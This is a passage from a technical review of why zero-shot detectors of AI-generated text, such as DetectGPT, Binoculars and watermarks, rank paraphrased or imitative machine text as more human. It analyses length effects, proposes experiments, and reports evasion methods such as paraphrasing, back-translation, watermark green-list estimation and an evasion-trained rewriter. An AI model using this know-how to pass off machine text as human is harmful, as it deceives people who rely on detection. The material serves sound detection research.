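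| DIPPER paraphrase | 800 | 500–640 | 38–48 |
| Full-length human text | 1,000 | 630–800 | 47–60 |

The DIPPER paraphrases have about twice as many blanks as T5 can supposedly handle, so this limit could have affected their result. The GPT-3.5 paraphrases are below the limit, but DetectGPT still scored them as more human than the human texts. The limit can't explain that result unless the human texts in that comparison were much longer than the paraphrases.

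The limit of 20 is also only a suggestion. With local source models, the code Mitchell and colleagues released produces passages of at most 200 tokens, which have at most 15 blanks. Either the length analysis used longer passages, or something else lowered the AUROC in the longest group. Either way, both reversals occurred at lengths well outside the range used for DetectGPT's main results.

The code also limits T5 to 150 tokens for filling all the blanks in a copy, including a numbered marker before each fill. With 45 blanks, the markers leave about 105 tokens, or 2.3 per fill, which is tight when each blank replaces two words. With 60 blanks, only 1.5 tokens per fill remain. If T5 doesn't return a fill for every blank, the code discards the copy, chooses new blanks and tries again. The copies it keeps of a long passage would therefore tend to be those with unusually short fills.

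Kirchenbauer and colleagues used the code's default settings unless they stated otherwise, and they don't mention raising this limit. The limit probably made the copies of their longer texts less representative of what T5 would normally write. The direction of its effect on $z$ is hard to predict because short fills may be common words, which would raise the copies' likelihood, or fragments that don't fit the sentence, which would lower it.

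Poor fills also explain low accuracy better than they explain a reversal, because they raise the scores of both classes and add noise. At equal lengths, this should move the AUROC towards 0.5. Poor fills would cause a reversal only if they raised the human scores more than the attacked ones, which could happen if the human passages were longer and so had more blanks.

### Human texts of a different length

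The human texts may have been longer. The last point on each DetectGPT curve, where the reversal appears, comes from full sequences instead of texts cut to a common length. The paper does not give the length of the human texts at these points. If nobody trimmed them, they were probably about 1,000 tokens long.

The original DetectGPT experiments avoided this problem by trimming each pair of passages to equal length. But the trimming happens in the code that generates the machine text, not in the code that calculates the scores. Kirchenbauer and colleagues connected the detector to their own system for generating and attacking text, so the passages would not have been trimmed this way unless they added a similar step.

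A difference in length could reverse the ranking by itself, because $z$ grows with the square root of length. Suppose human text has an average $z$ of $0.05\sqrt{T}$ and attacked text has $0.07\sqrt{T}$, so attacked text scores higher at every common length. At 300 tokens the averages are 0.87 and 1.21. If the human texts are 1,000 tokens long and the attacked ones 300, the comparison becomes

$$0.05\sqrt{1000} = 1.58 \quad \text{against} \quad 0.07\sqrt{300} = 1.21$$

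and human text scores higher. If $z$ varies between passages with a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC falls from 0.60 to 0.40 without any change in the texts' style.

This argument holds only if human text has a positive average $z$. If the average were zero, longer human passages would score no higher than short ones. A positive average is plausible with LLaMA-7B as the scorer, but the only direct evidence for it is the score charts in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' paper, which does not list the plotted values.

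Unequal lengths are a much better explanation for GPT-3.5 than for DIPPER. Going from 300 to 1,000 tokens multiplies $z$ by 1.83, but going from 800 to 1,000 multiplies it by only 1.12. With the same human average of $0.05\sqrt{T}$ and the same spread, the mismatch for GPT-3.5 could reverse any ranking with a true AUROC of up to about 0.69. For DIPPER, the true AUROC would have to be below about 0.55, meaning that DetectGPT could already barely distinguish the paraphrases from human text. That is possible, since DetectGPT was probably weak on LLaMA's text even before the attack.

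Janga and Zhan's measurements show how strongly a length mismatch can affect a real detector. If their log-likelihood scores are treated as normally distributed, which they found to be a close approximation, the AUROC is about 0.53 when all texts have 10 tokens and 0.77 when all have 200. It falls to about 0.06, an almost complete reversal of the correct ranking, when the machine texts have 10 tokens and the human texts have 200. This reversal comes entirely from comparing texts of different lengths, although the ratio of lengths is far more extreme than in the 2023 experiment and the cause is different, since short passages give GPT-2 too little context to predict them well.

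The direction of such an effect depends on the detector. Janga and Zhan also set thresholds on 200-token human texts at a 5% false positive rate and applied them to 10-token human texts. The false positive rate fell to 1.0% with log-likelihood, because short texts score lower on average. It rose to 29.4% with Binoculars, because short texts have the same average score but vary more, so more of them exceed the threshold.

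Janga and Zhan's remedy is to set a separate threshold for each range of lengths, using human texts in that range. Across 300 random divisions of their data, this kept the average false positive rate between 4.93% and 5.02% for every detector and length. Separate thresholds would prevent a detector from wrongly flagging human texts because of their length, but they would not help if it scores machine texts as more human than human texts of the same length.

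Unequal lengths can't explain every reversal, because Krishna and colleagues got below-chance results with texts of equal length. But they tested only one length, about 300 tokens, so their result is evidence that paraphrasing can cause a reversal, not that the reversal appears only as passages get longer. The evidence for that trend comes from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, and unequal lengths could have produced it.

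### Summaries and missing texts

In these curves, $T$ is the amount of the paraphrase that the detector sees, not the length of the text that GPT-3.5 received. For a given attack, every point comes from paraphrases of texts about 1,000 tokens long. The 100-token point uses the beginnings of the same summaries that the 300-token point uses in full, so the degree of summarising is the same across the curve. GPT-3.5 did shorten long inputs more than short ones, but that doesn't explain why its paraphrases scored worse at larger values of $T$.

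Summarising could still contribute if GPT-3.5 reworded the first paragraphs closely and compressed the rest. The later part of the output would then contain less of LLaMA's wording, and the per-blank difference would fall along the passage, as in the crossing model. Kirchenbauer and colleagues do not report where the cuts occurred. The ranking also reversed for DIPPER, which returned about 80% of its input's length, so heavy summarising isn't necessary for the reversal.

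The shrinking number of texts at large $T$ is an even weaker explanation. Kirchenbauer and colleagues warn that the watermark curves become less certain beyond the average length of the attacked texts, because fewer texts are long enough to measure there. The last DetectGPT points don't have this problem, because they use the full set of texts, whatever their lengths. A smaller sample would also add error in both directions, but too little to produce a clear reversal with both paraphrasers. With 250 passages in each class instead of 500, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 rises from 0.018 to 0.026.

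Losing texts could bias the results if the ones that remain are unusual. The longest paraphrases are those the paraphraser shortened least, and they probably keep more of the original wording. Their scores should be closer to those of unedited machine text, so keeping only these paraphrases would make a reversal less likely.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The easiest way to test whether unequal lengths caused the reversal is to cut each human continuation to the length of the paraphrase it is compared with, then recalculate the AUROC at the largest lengths. The shortened human texts would need new perturbed copies and new scores, while the attacked texts would keep their existing scores. If the AUROC rises above 0.5, unequal lengths caused the reversal. This seems fairly likely for GPT-3.5 and less likely for DIPPER.

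If either reversal remains, a larger experiment could look for its cause. It should use the same passages at every length, so that no texts drop out. Each human text, unedited machine text and paraphrase would need to be at least 800 tokens long, and the researchers would cut all of them to lengths such as 100, 200, 400 and 800 tokens. If they use a general-purpose model to paraphrase, they could give it one paragraph at a time to keep it from summarising. The unedited machine text would provide the baseline that the 2023 charts lack.

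Researchers should run every test twice, once with T5 filling all the blanks together and once in smaller batches. The released code can already mask the text in several rounds, though it defaults to one. In an 800-token passage, three rounds that each blank out 5% of the words would give T5 between 13 and 16 blanks at a time. Slightly fewer than 15% of the original words would change, because a later round can blank out words that an earlier one replaced. The 150-token output limit should also be raised when T5 fills all the blanks together, so that the comparison doesn't confuse the effect of truncated output with that of the number of blanks.

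| Cause of the reversal | Equal lengths, all blanks together | Equal lengths, small batches |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal lengths | No reversal | No reversal |
| T5 losing track of the blanks | Reversal in long passages | No reversal |
| A real change in the text along the passage | Reversal in long passages | Reversal in long passages |

To test whether the difference between human and paraphrased text changes along the passage, researchers could put all the blanks in one quarter of an 800-token passage at a time and leave the other three quarters as context. If human writing gains more from context than paraphrased text does, paraphrases should score higher in the first quarter and human text in the last. If the per-blank difference is the same in all four quarters, the explanation based on context is wrong. The results should include both the average difference and the AUROC, because a few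 very bad replacement words can make the two measures lead to opposite conclusions about which kind of text scores higher.

The experiment also needs several source models and paraphrasers. Including a source model that DetectGPT detects well, such as GPT-2 XL, would show whether the reversal depends on weak detection before paraphrasing. Comparing DIPPER with a paraphraser unrelated to T5 would show whether it depends on the paraphraser's resemblance to the mask-filling model. Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported that DetectGPT took over 12 hours to process one set of about 500 passages. At that speed, testing four sets of texts at each of four lengths would take at least eight days per source model, not counting any repeats in smaller batches.

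## Whether a reversed score can be turned round and used

If paraphrased machine text scores below human text, a detector could flag low scores instead of high ones. Changing the sign of every score turns an AUROC of $A$ into $1-A$, so 0.171 becomes 0.829. The reversed detector would be useful, but only to someone who already knows that any machine text being tested is paraphrased.

### What flipping costs

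The 0.171 is the AUROC of plain log-likelihood on GPT-2's news articles after the Parrot paraphrase. The same detector had reached 0.879 on the unedited articles. Because AUROC averages over pairs of texts, its value for a mixture of machine texts is the weighted average of the parts. If a share $\lambda$ of the machine texts is attacked, then

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,A_{\text{attacked}}$$

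When half of the machine texts are attacked, the original score gives 0.525 and the flipped score gives 0.475. Both are close to chance, although the score separates each half from human text quite well when that half is tested alone. Flipping helps only when more than about 54% of the machine texts are attacked. At 90%, the flipped score gives 0.76.

People who run detectors don't know $\lambda$, and their choice of rule can change it. Once writers learn that the flipped detector flags low scores, they can submit machine text unedited, and the detector's AUROC on that text is 0.121.

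DetectGPT would gain even less from flipping its scores. In the one test where a single Parrot paraphrase reversed them, on news text generated by OPT-1.3B, its AUROC fell from 0.900 to 0.453. Flipping would help only if about 90% or more of the machine texts were paraphrased, and the flipped AUROC could not exceed 0.547.

The right direction for the score also depends on the kind of text. In *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three language models on the works of seven literary authors, then had the models continue passages by those authors. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.09 on the unparaphrased imitations by one of the models, Qwen3-4B, but 0.99 on a larger Qwen model's imitations of blog posts. Reversing the score to suit the literary imitations would therefore make the detector almost always rank human and machine blog posts in the wrong order.

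Even the detector's own settings can change the direction of its score. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) studies a score that, like DetectGPT's, depends on how an input responds to small changes. The detector adds noise to an image and measures how far a vision model's representation of the image moves, assuming that the representations of real photographs move less.

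| Noise level | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The figures are AUROCs for two of the seven image generators in the test. At the middle setting, flipping the score would improve detection for Stable Diffusion but make it much worse for BigGAN. Zhou and Wang recommend checking the sign on each family of generators before setting any threshold. They also tried averaging several scores, but no average beat the best single score, which they attribute to some scores being reversed for some generators.

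### Flagging both ends

A detector can flag any score outside the usual human range, whether high or low, which removes the need to choose a direction. However, it then falsely flags human writing at both ends of the human distribution. Keeping the total false positive rate at 5% might mean allowing 2.5% at each end, which raises the upper threshold and causes the detector to miss more unedited machine text.

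The table estimates the effect for log-likelihood on GPT-2's news text, assuming all scores follow bell curves of equal width. Every rule has a 5% false positive rate.

| Rule | Unedited machine text caught | Paraphrased text caught | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag high scores | 50% | 0.1% | 25% |
| Flag low scores | under 0.1% | 38% | 19% |
| Flag both ends | 38% | 27% | 32% |

Flagging both ends works best of the three for the mixture, so the idea has some value, but the percentages are probably too high. At a 1% false positive rate, the same assumptions predict that the detector catches 25% of the unedited texts, but it caught 11%.

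The two-ended rule also fails when a paraphrase scores close to the human average. Log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.497 on paraphrased Kafkai articles. If those scores are spread like human scores, the rule catches 5% of the articles, the same share as it flags among human texts. An attacker who can query the detector could generate several paraphrases and keep the one that scores closest to the human average.

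False positives at the high end would fall on people who write predictably, and those at the low end on different people. Santiago Schnell's essay *Who Wrote This?* (2026), which shares its title with the paper on news and stories cited earlier, describes a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays on average, and 12% after ChatGPT had enriched the vocabulary. A rule that also flags low scores would still wrongly flag predictable writers, and would add people with unusual vocabularies.

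A low threshold would also flag people who edit their own work with a thesaurus. Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words in human and machine texts with synonyms. The human texts' log-likelihood scores fell by 0.77 of the original gap between the human and machine averages. This drop is harmless if the only threshold is at the high end, because the edited human texts move away from it. If we again assume bell curves, a low threshold that flags 2.5% of unedited human texts would flag roughly 11% of the edited ones.

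Janga and Zhan found that human scores under Binoculars have a long tail on the low side. A low threshold set as far below the human average as the high threshold is above it would therefore flag more human texts than the high threshold does.

### What a reversal proves

A strong reversal is good evidence that attacked text differs from human text. The usual measure of the difference is the total variation distance, TV. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of texts:

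$$\mathrm{TV}(M,H) = \max_{S}\,\lvert M(S) - H(S)\rvert = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \lvert M(x) - H(x)\rvert$$

$M$ is the distribution of machine text and $H$ is the distribution of human text. The total variation distance (TV) between them is 0 when they are identical and 1 when no text could come from both. If a detector flags 60% of machine texts and 20% of human ones, TV is at least 0.4. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, the lowest error rate any detector can achieve is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\mathrm{TV})$.

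Sadasivan and colleagues proved that TV also limits the AUROC of every detector:

$$\text{AUROC} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{TV}^2$$

The proof starts from the true and false positive rates at any threshold, which are the probabilities that $M$ and $H$ give to the set of flagged texts. The true positive rate can therefore exceed the false positive rate by at most TV, and it can't exceed 1. The right-hand side is the area under the highest curve that meets both limits.

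Sadasivan and colleagues used the bound to argue that detection will get harder as models imitate people better. At a TV of 0.2, for instance, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. But the inequality also works in the other direction, because an observed AUROC puts a floor under TV. A flipped score is a detector too, so a reversed AUROC of $A$ implies

$$\mathrm{TV} \ge 1 - \sqrt{2A}$$

For $A = 0.171$ this gives a TV of at least 0.415, with a sampling error of about 0.03 either way for 1,000 texts in each class. Some detector could therefore tell these paraphrases from these human articles with an error rate of 29% or less. Log-likelihood still separated the two, but the detector failed because it always took a higher score to mean machine text.

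The floor is much lower for DetectGPT, whose AUROC of 0.453 on OPT-1.3B's text implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.05. We can't calculate a floor for the LLaMA experiment by Kirchenbauer and colleagues because the paper shows curves without values.

An AUROC near 0.5 does not prove that two kinds of text are alike. The half-and-half mixture above has an AUROC of 0.525, which implies only that the TV is at least 0.03. But the two-ended rule in the table catches 32% of the mixture while flagging 5% of human texts, which requires a TV of at least 0.27.

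### More text and the best possible detector

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) argued against the pessimistic reading of the bound because a detector can often use several samples from the same source, such as posts from one social media account. If the samples are independent and the human and machine distributions differ at all, the TV between $n$ machine samples and $n$ human samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows. A TV of 0.1 limits the AUROC to about 0.6 for a single sample, but with enough samples the limit approaches 1.

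By their analysis, the number of samples needed to reach an AUROC of $A$ grows as

$$\frac{1}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{1-A}$$

where $\delta$ is the TV for one sample. Sentences in a document are not independent, and for that case Chakraborty and colleagues add terms that increase the number. Detection remains possible in their analysis but needs more text.

This result applies to the best possible detector, which compares the probability of the text under $M$ with its probability under $H$. More text can't make that detector worse, because the extra words can always be ignored. DetectGPT has neither distribution. After DIPPER rewrites LLaMA's text, $M$ is the distribution of the rewritten text, which LLaMA's probabilities no longer describe, and DetectGPT has no model of human writing. It computes one fixed statistic, and if the average of that statistic for machine text falls on the human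 side, more text makes the wrong answer more consistent.

Chakraborty and colleagues state that AUROC lies between ½ and 1, which excludes reversed scores by definition. That range is correct for the best possible detector, which would never rank texts backwards. Their experiments mostly used trained classifiers, which learn from labelled examples whether each feature indicates human or machine text. When they paraphrased the machine text with Parrot, one classifier's accuracy fell by about 15% but still improved as the texts got longer.

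*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* proves under its assumptions that, at some levels of editing, a detector that averages token scores loses all its power in the worst case as texts get longer, while a slightly altered version becomes perfect. The alteration, called clipping, raises every token score below a floor to that floor.

To illustrate the theorem, suppose that human tokens score 0 on average, machine tokens score 1 on average, and the lowest possible score is −10. An editor replaces 15% of the machine's tokens with words that score −10. The machine text now averages $0.85 - 1.5 = -0.65$, which is below the human average, and a longer text makes this reversal more certain. If every score below −2 is raised to −2, the edited text averages at least $0.85 - 0.3 = 0.55$. The human average rises too, but to at most 0.16 if only 2% of human tokens score below −2.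 The machine text then scores higher than the human text again, and a longer text makes this correct order more certain.

Clipping keeps the original direction, so unlike flipping, it still lets detectors catch unedited machine text, though most lost a few percentage points on it. When human passages replaced a random 20% of each machine text, clipping raised Binoculars' detection rate from 59% to 86% at a 5% false positive rate. It helped less against paraphrasing, raising the token-rank detector's rate from 28% to 36% but leaving those of log-likelihood and Binoculars unchanged. A paraphrase spreads its changes over the whole text, so there may be few extreme scores to clip. The tests did not include DetectGPT.

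### A score whose human average is known

The watermark that Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared with DetectGPT avoids the problem of direction, which helps explain why its accuracy kept rising with length in that comparison. The marked tokens are "green" and make up a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary at each step. The detector uses the secret marking rule to count the green tokens, $|s|$, among the $T$ tokens of the text:

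$$z = \frac{|s| - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

This $z$ is not DetectGPT's. A writer who doesn't know the rule picks green tokens at a rate of about $\gamma$, whatever the subject, style or language model involved. Unmarked text therefore has an average $z$ of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1 at every length. With $\gamma = 0.25$, a text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones, give or take 6, so 75 green tokens give a $z$ of 4.1. No sample of human writing is needed to work this out. (Repetition makes it slightly inexact, because in the simplest version of the scheme a repeated pair of tokens gets the same colour every time.)

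Paraphrasing removes green tokens, but the replacements are still green at the rate $\gamma$, and any phrases that survive keep their excess. If the text still has a fraction $\varepsilon$ more green tokens than chance, so that $|s| = \gamma T(1+\varepsilon)$, substituting into the formula and solving for $T$ gives

$$T = \frac{z^2(1-\gamma)}{\varepsilon^2\gamma}$$

For $z = 4$, $\gamma = 0.25$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the length needed is about 530 tokens. At that length the average marked text just reaches the threshold, so about half of marked texts pass. Unmarked text would pass about 3 times in 100,000. If $\varepsilon$ falls to 0.15, the length needed rises to about 2,100 tokens.

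A paraphraser that doesn't know the colours can push $\varepsilon$ towards zero but has no way to push it below zero. The results agree with this. In *LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized* (2026), a DIPPER paraphrase lowered a watermark's AUROC from 0.996 to 0.701 on answers written by Llama 3. When Sadasivan and colleagues repeatedly paraphrased watermarked texts of 50 or 100 tokens, detection fell to about chance.

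Someone who learns the watermark's colours can reverse even this test. Sadasivan and colleagues queried a watermarked OPT-1.3B a million times to estimate the green lists for 181 common words, then built a tool to help people write with green words. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.013 because the human text now looked more heavily watermarked than the model's. Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe a version that bases the colours on more of the surrounding tokens, which makes the rule harder to discover.

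The watermark test works only if the model's owner applied the watermark. Text from any other model has an average $z$ of about 0, as human writing does, so using more text doesn't help the test detect it.

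## Which other zero-shot detectors reverse, and when

Other detectors can also reverse, even without paraphrasing. In work from 2025 and 2026, plain log-likelihood, Fast-DetectGPT, Lastde and even some trained classifiers have AUROCs well below 0.5, often on unedited machine text. But a DIPPER paraphrase reversed none of the nine detectors that Shill and Nandi tested in 2026.

### Newer detectors under paraphrase

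Shill and Nandi drew 1,440 human and 720 machine documents from each of two public collections, RAID and DetectRL. The RAID sample covers eight kinds of text and 11 source models. Each model generated some texts with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, and others with random sampling. The DetectRL sample covers four kinds of text and four models: GPT-3.5-turbo, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2 70B.

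On RAID, paraphrasing with DIPPER made the machine scores more uniform, which raised the AUROC of five detectors but lowered the detection rate of all nine at a 1% false positive rate. The reason may be that RAID mixes text from different source models, and DIPPER replaces their wording with its own. Detectors can score these models very differently. Binoculars, for instance, had an AUROC of 1.000 on ChatGPT, its best source model, and 0.430 on the older model MPT, its worst.

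On DetectRL, by contrast, paraphrasing with DIPPER slightly raised the AUROC of all nine detectors, and five of them caught more machine texts than before. At a 1% false positive rate, the detection rate rose from 73% to 78% for Binoculars and from 65% to 72% for Fast-DetectGPT scoring with GPT-Neo.

In *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025), a T5-based paraphraser lowered AUROC only slightly. Across three combinations of dataset and source model, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell by 0.015 to 0.027. The AUROC of Lastde++, a version of Lastde that compares the passage with sampled alternatives, fell by 0.007 to 0.052. No AUROC dropped below 0.89.

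Back-translation, which paraphrases a text by translating it into another language and back, had a much larger effect. On DetectRL it cut the AUROC of log-likelihood from 0.91 to 0.25, a strong reversal, whereas DIPPER left it at 0.92 on the same documents. Fast-DetectGPT fell from 0.90 to 0.46. Binoculars ended at 0.60, but its detection rate at a 1% false positive rate dropped from 73% to 9%. The DIPPER results therefore don't generalize to all paraphrasing. Shill and Nandi also cite a rewriter that other researchers trained to evade detection. It cut the average detection rate to 0.1% at a 1% false positive rate.

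Shill and Nandi also found that a third of the records labelled human in one of DetectRL's prepared test sets contain machine text. They avoided the problem by sampling from the original files. The earlier result for DetectGPT on DetectRL, an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.36, could come from affected data, but the mislabelling would not explain the reversal. Comparing machine text with mislabelled machine text should give an AUROC of about 0.5, which pulls the overall figure towards chance. If a third of the human labels were wrong, an observed 0.35 would mean a true AUROC of about 0.28.

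### Editing the human text as well

Most studies edit the machine text and compare it with untouched human text. Shill and Nandi call this one-sided, and add a two-sided test in which the human text gets the same edit. If $S$ is the detector's score, $H$ and $M$ are the human and machine texts, and the subscript $a$ marks texts after the edit, the two measures are

$$\text{AUROC}_1 = \text{AUROC}\big(S(H),\, S(M_a)\big), \qquad \text{AUROC}_2 = \text{AUROC}\big(S(H_a),\, S(M_a)\big)$$

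They also count how many edited human texts score above a threshold set to flag 1% of unedited ones.

| Detector | Collection and edit | No edit | Machine text edited | Both edited | Edited human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | RAID, DIPPER | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 14% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | RAID, DIPPER | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 20% |
| Log-likelihood | RAID, DIPPER | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.67 | under 1% |
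| Log-likelihood | RAID, invisible characters | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 98% |
| Binoculars | DetectRL, back-translation | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.76 | under 1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | DetectRL, back-translation | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.76 | under 1% |
| Log-likelihood | DetectRL, back-translation | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.85 | under 1% |
| RADAR | DetectRL, back-translation | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 37% |

In the DIPPER rows, the gains for Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT disappear once the human text is paraphrased too. A person who ran their own essay through DIPPER would have a 14% to 20% chance of being wrongly flagged by these two detectors. Over both collections, 39 of the 162 combinations of detector and edit had a higher AUROC than on clean text when only the machine text was edited, and none had a significant gain when the human text was edited as well.

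For log-likelihood, back-translation shows the opposite pattern. The AUROC for back-translated machine text is 0.25 against untouched human text but 0.85 against back-translated human text. Back-translation evidently lowers the likelihood of any text but removes little of the difference between human and machine text. The comparison with untouched human text reverses because only the machine text's likelihood has been lowered.

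Another of Shill and Nandi's experiments has the same pattern in its average scores. They paraphrased 100 human and 100 machine documents five times each to test whether scoring the paraphrases would work better than scoring the original. It worked worse, with Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC falling from 0.95 to 0.81. Its average score fell from 4.56 to −0.50 for machine text and from −0.24 to −1.68 for human text. The paraphrased machine text therefore averaged slightly below the untouched human text but well above the paraphrased human text.

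This matters for the 2023 result because Kirchenbauer and colleagues paraphrased only the machine text before comparing it with human text. If DIPPER and GPT-3.5 also lower the DetectGPT score of human writing, the machine text might still have ranked higher had they paraphrased the human continuations too.

Shill and Nandi go too far in concluding that the one-sided gains are not real. If honest writers never insert invisible characters, finding them is good evidence, and the detector would achieve the one-sided figure of 1.00. The two-sided figure is the relevant one if honest writers use the same tool, as many do with paraphrasers and translation software.

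#### Equal lengths, and the missing rerun

In a separate analysis of length, Shill and Nandi cut a fifth of the RAID documents to 50, 100 and 200 words. They cut human and machine texts alike so that the AUROC would not compare short texts with long ones. The benefit of cutting both is clearest for RADAR. With a threshold set on full-length human text, its detection rate appeared to rise from 24% to 74% on 50-word machine texts, but it also flagged 61% of the 50-word human texts. Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 72% to 32% at 50 words with no rise in false positives, and Binoculars hardly changed.

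They did not combine these cuts with paraphrasing or test DetectGPT. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of DetectGPT on paraphrased text at several lengths in 2025 or 2026, so the only evidence for the trend that Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported is still their own experiment. A rerun should now take less effort, because *DetectZoo* (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026) provides a toolkit that runs DetectGPT and 35 other text detectors through one interface.

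### Text that imitates an author

Gao and colleagues report the largest set of reversals on unparaphrased text. They had language models imitate literary authors and bloggers, then scored the imitations with seven detectors, using GPT-J as the scoring model. On the imitations, 93 of 147 AUROCs were below 0.5, compared with 25 of 140 on M4, a general collection of machine text.

The entropy detector distorts this comparison because it accounts for 15 of the 25 low results on M4 but only 3 of the 93 on literature. Without it, the counts are 10 of 120 (8%) on M4 and 90 of 126 (71%) on literature, a wider gap than in the published totals.

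Gao and colleagues call their explanation the feature-inversion trap. They propose that detectors rely on some property that machine text has more of than human text in ordinary writing, and less of when the machine imitates a particular author. To find such a property, they took the internal activations of GPT-2 as it read each text. Let $v_G$ be the machine activations minus the human ones for a pair of general texts, and $v_S$ the same difference for a pair of literary texts. For a direction $w$ in the space of activations, the product $(w^\top v_G)(w^\top v_S)$ is negative if the difference between machine and human text changes sign. They looked for the direction of unit length that makes the sum of these products as low as possible:

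$$w^* = \arg\min_{\lVert w\rVert = 1} w^\top A\, w, \qquad A = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum\left(v_G v_S^\top + v_S v_G^\top\right)$$

The solution is the eigenvector of $A$ with the smallest eigenvalue. For example, suppose there are only two features, and that machine text exceeds human text by (2, 1) in general writing and by (1, −3) in imitations. Multiplying the two differences gives 2 for the first feature and −3 for the second, so the search would favour the second.

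The direction $w^*$ predicts how detectors behave, which is better evidence than its existence, since a search like this will find some reversing direction in almost any data with hundreds of dimensions. Across 45 subsets of the data, the gap between human and machine text along $w^*$ had a rank correlation of at least 0.77 in absolute value with the AUROC of every detector except entropy, where it was about 0.6 with the opposite sign. Gao and colleagues also shuffled the tokens of texts until the texts were meaningless, then tested how well the detectors separated those at one end of the direction from those at the other. Six detectors had average AUROCs above 0.6, and entropy's was below 0.4. Along a direction at right angles to $w^*$, all seven were between 0.4 and 0.6.

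The reversal seems to be related to word variety. On one measure of it, general human text scored 10.0 and general machine text 6.6, but Jane Austen's prose scored 12.0 and a model's imitation of it 13.1. Detectors that treat predictable text as machine-written would then rank the imitation as more human than Austen's own prose.

Other causes may contribute. The seven authors include Austen, Dickens and Twain, whose books are widely available online, and GPT-J may have seen them in training. That would raise the scores of the human passages without changing the machine text. Austen also had the lowest log-likelihood AUROC of the seven, between 0.02 and 0.09, for each of the three models that imitated them. $w^*$ does not explain why results differ within M4, where the correlations were weaker, so the trap does not explain reversals in general.

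A RoBERTa classifier easily distinguished the imitations from the originals after training on the literary texts, scoring 0.9996. When trained on M4, it had scored 0.53, about chance.

### Source models and languages

Detectors can reverse even more sharply without any imitation. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on GEN, a collection of about 250 pairs of human and machine texts for each of eight source models. With Falcon-7B as the scoring model, log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.028 on unedited text from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and 0.783 on unedited text from the larger GPT-OSS-120B. Five of the seven existing detectors in the study scored below 0.5 on the same five source models and above 0.5 on the other three, so these detectors tend to fail together.

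Tang and colleagues' own detector, called context perturbation discrepancy, avoids most of these reversals by scoring each token twice. One score uses all the preceding text, and the other uses only the token immediately before. If $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the model's predictions in the two cases, the token $x_t$ contributes

$$\delta_t = \log\frac{p_t(x_t)}{q_t(x_t)} - \sum_v p_t(v)\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

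The first term is how much the earlier context helped predict this token. The second is the expected value of the first under the model, taken over every possible token $v$. The detector adds up the contributions and divides the sum by its expected standard deviation. Its AUROC was 0.942 on GEN as a whole and 0.784 on GPT-OSS-20B, where log-likelihood almost completely reversed.

Splitting this score into its two halves shows which part reverses. The half that uses the full context is the same quantity that Fast-DetectGPT has in its numerator when one model fills both roles. By itself, averaged over tokens, it had an AUROC of 0.421 on GEN. The half that uses only the previous token had 0.928, and the two together 0.952. On another collection, HART, the full-context half was the stronger one, at 0.879 against 0.654, and the combination reached 0.983. (Tang and colleagues chose the one-token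 context using separate GEN texts from the same eight models, which may flatter the GEN figures slightly.)

Changing the scoring model can matter as much as changing the source. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026) tested detectors on Kazakh, using human passages that were online before ChatGPT's release. The AUROCs below are all for the same 1,530 human and 1,274 machine passages.

| Scoring models | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
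|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.509 | 0.475 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.664 | 0.814 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.931 | 0.761 |

With Qwen3-4B, both detectors were close to chance. Fast-DetectGPT did reverse (95% interval 0.454 to 0.493), but by too little to matter. The scoring model, rather than the language, caused the failure, since Binoculars worked well on the same passages with Gemma. The figures are somewhat uncertain because a native speaker who checked 52 of the human passages judged only 33 valid and thought 5 read like machine translation.

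Trained classifiers can reverse too. One public classifier, trained on English, had an AUROC of 0.292 on the Kazakh passages and flagged 81% of the human-written ones as machine-generated.

DetectZoo (Ebrahimi et al.) reports milder results for text. Statistical detectors fall close to chance when a model rewrites or polishes an existing text, but do much better when the model writes from scratch. GPT-4o and Qwen2-7B were consistently the hardest source models to detect, and Llama 3 was the easiest. A detector tested on only one source model could therefore look much better than it is.

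### What decides the direction

For plain log-likelihood, the direction follows from a standard identity. The application to reversals here is this text's own reasoning. Suppose a writer chooses each token from a distribution $r$, and the scoring model's distribution is $p$. The average log-likelihood of a token is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{r}[\log p] = -\big(H(r) + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p)\big)$$

with entropy and KL divergence as in the earlier formula for DetectGPT's average score. If $h$ is the distribution of human writers, machine text scores below human text on average when

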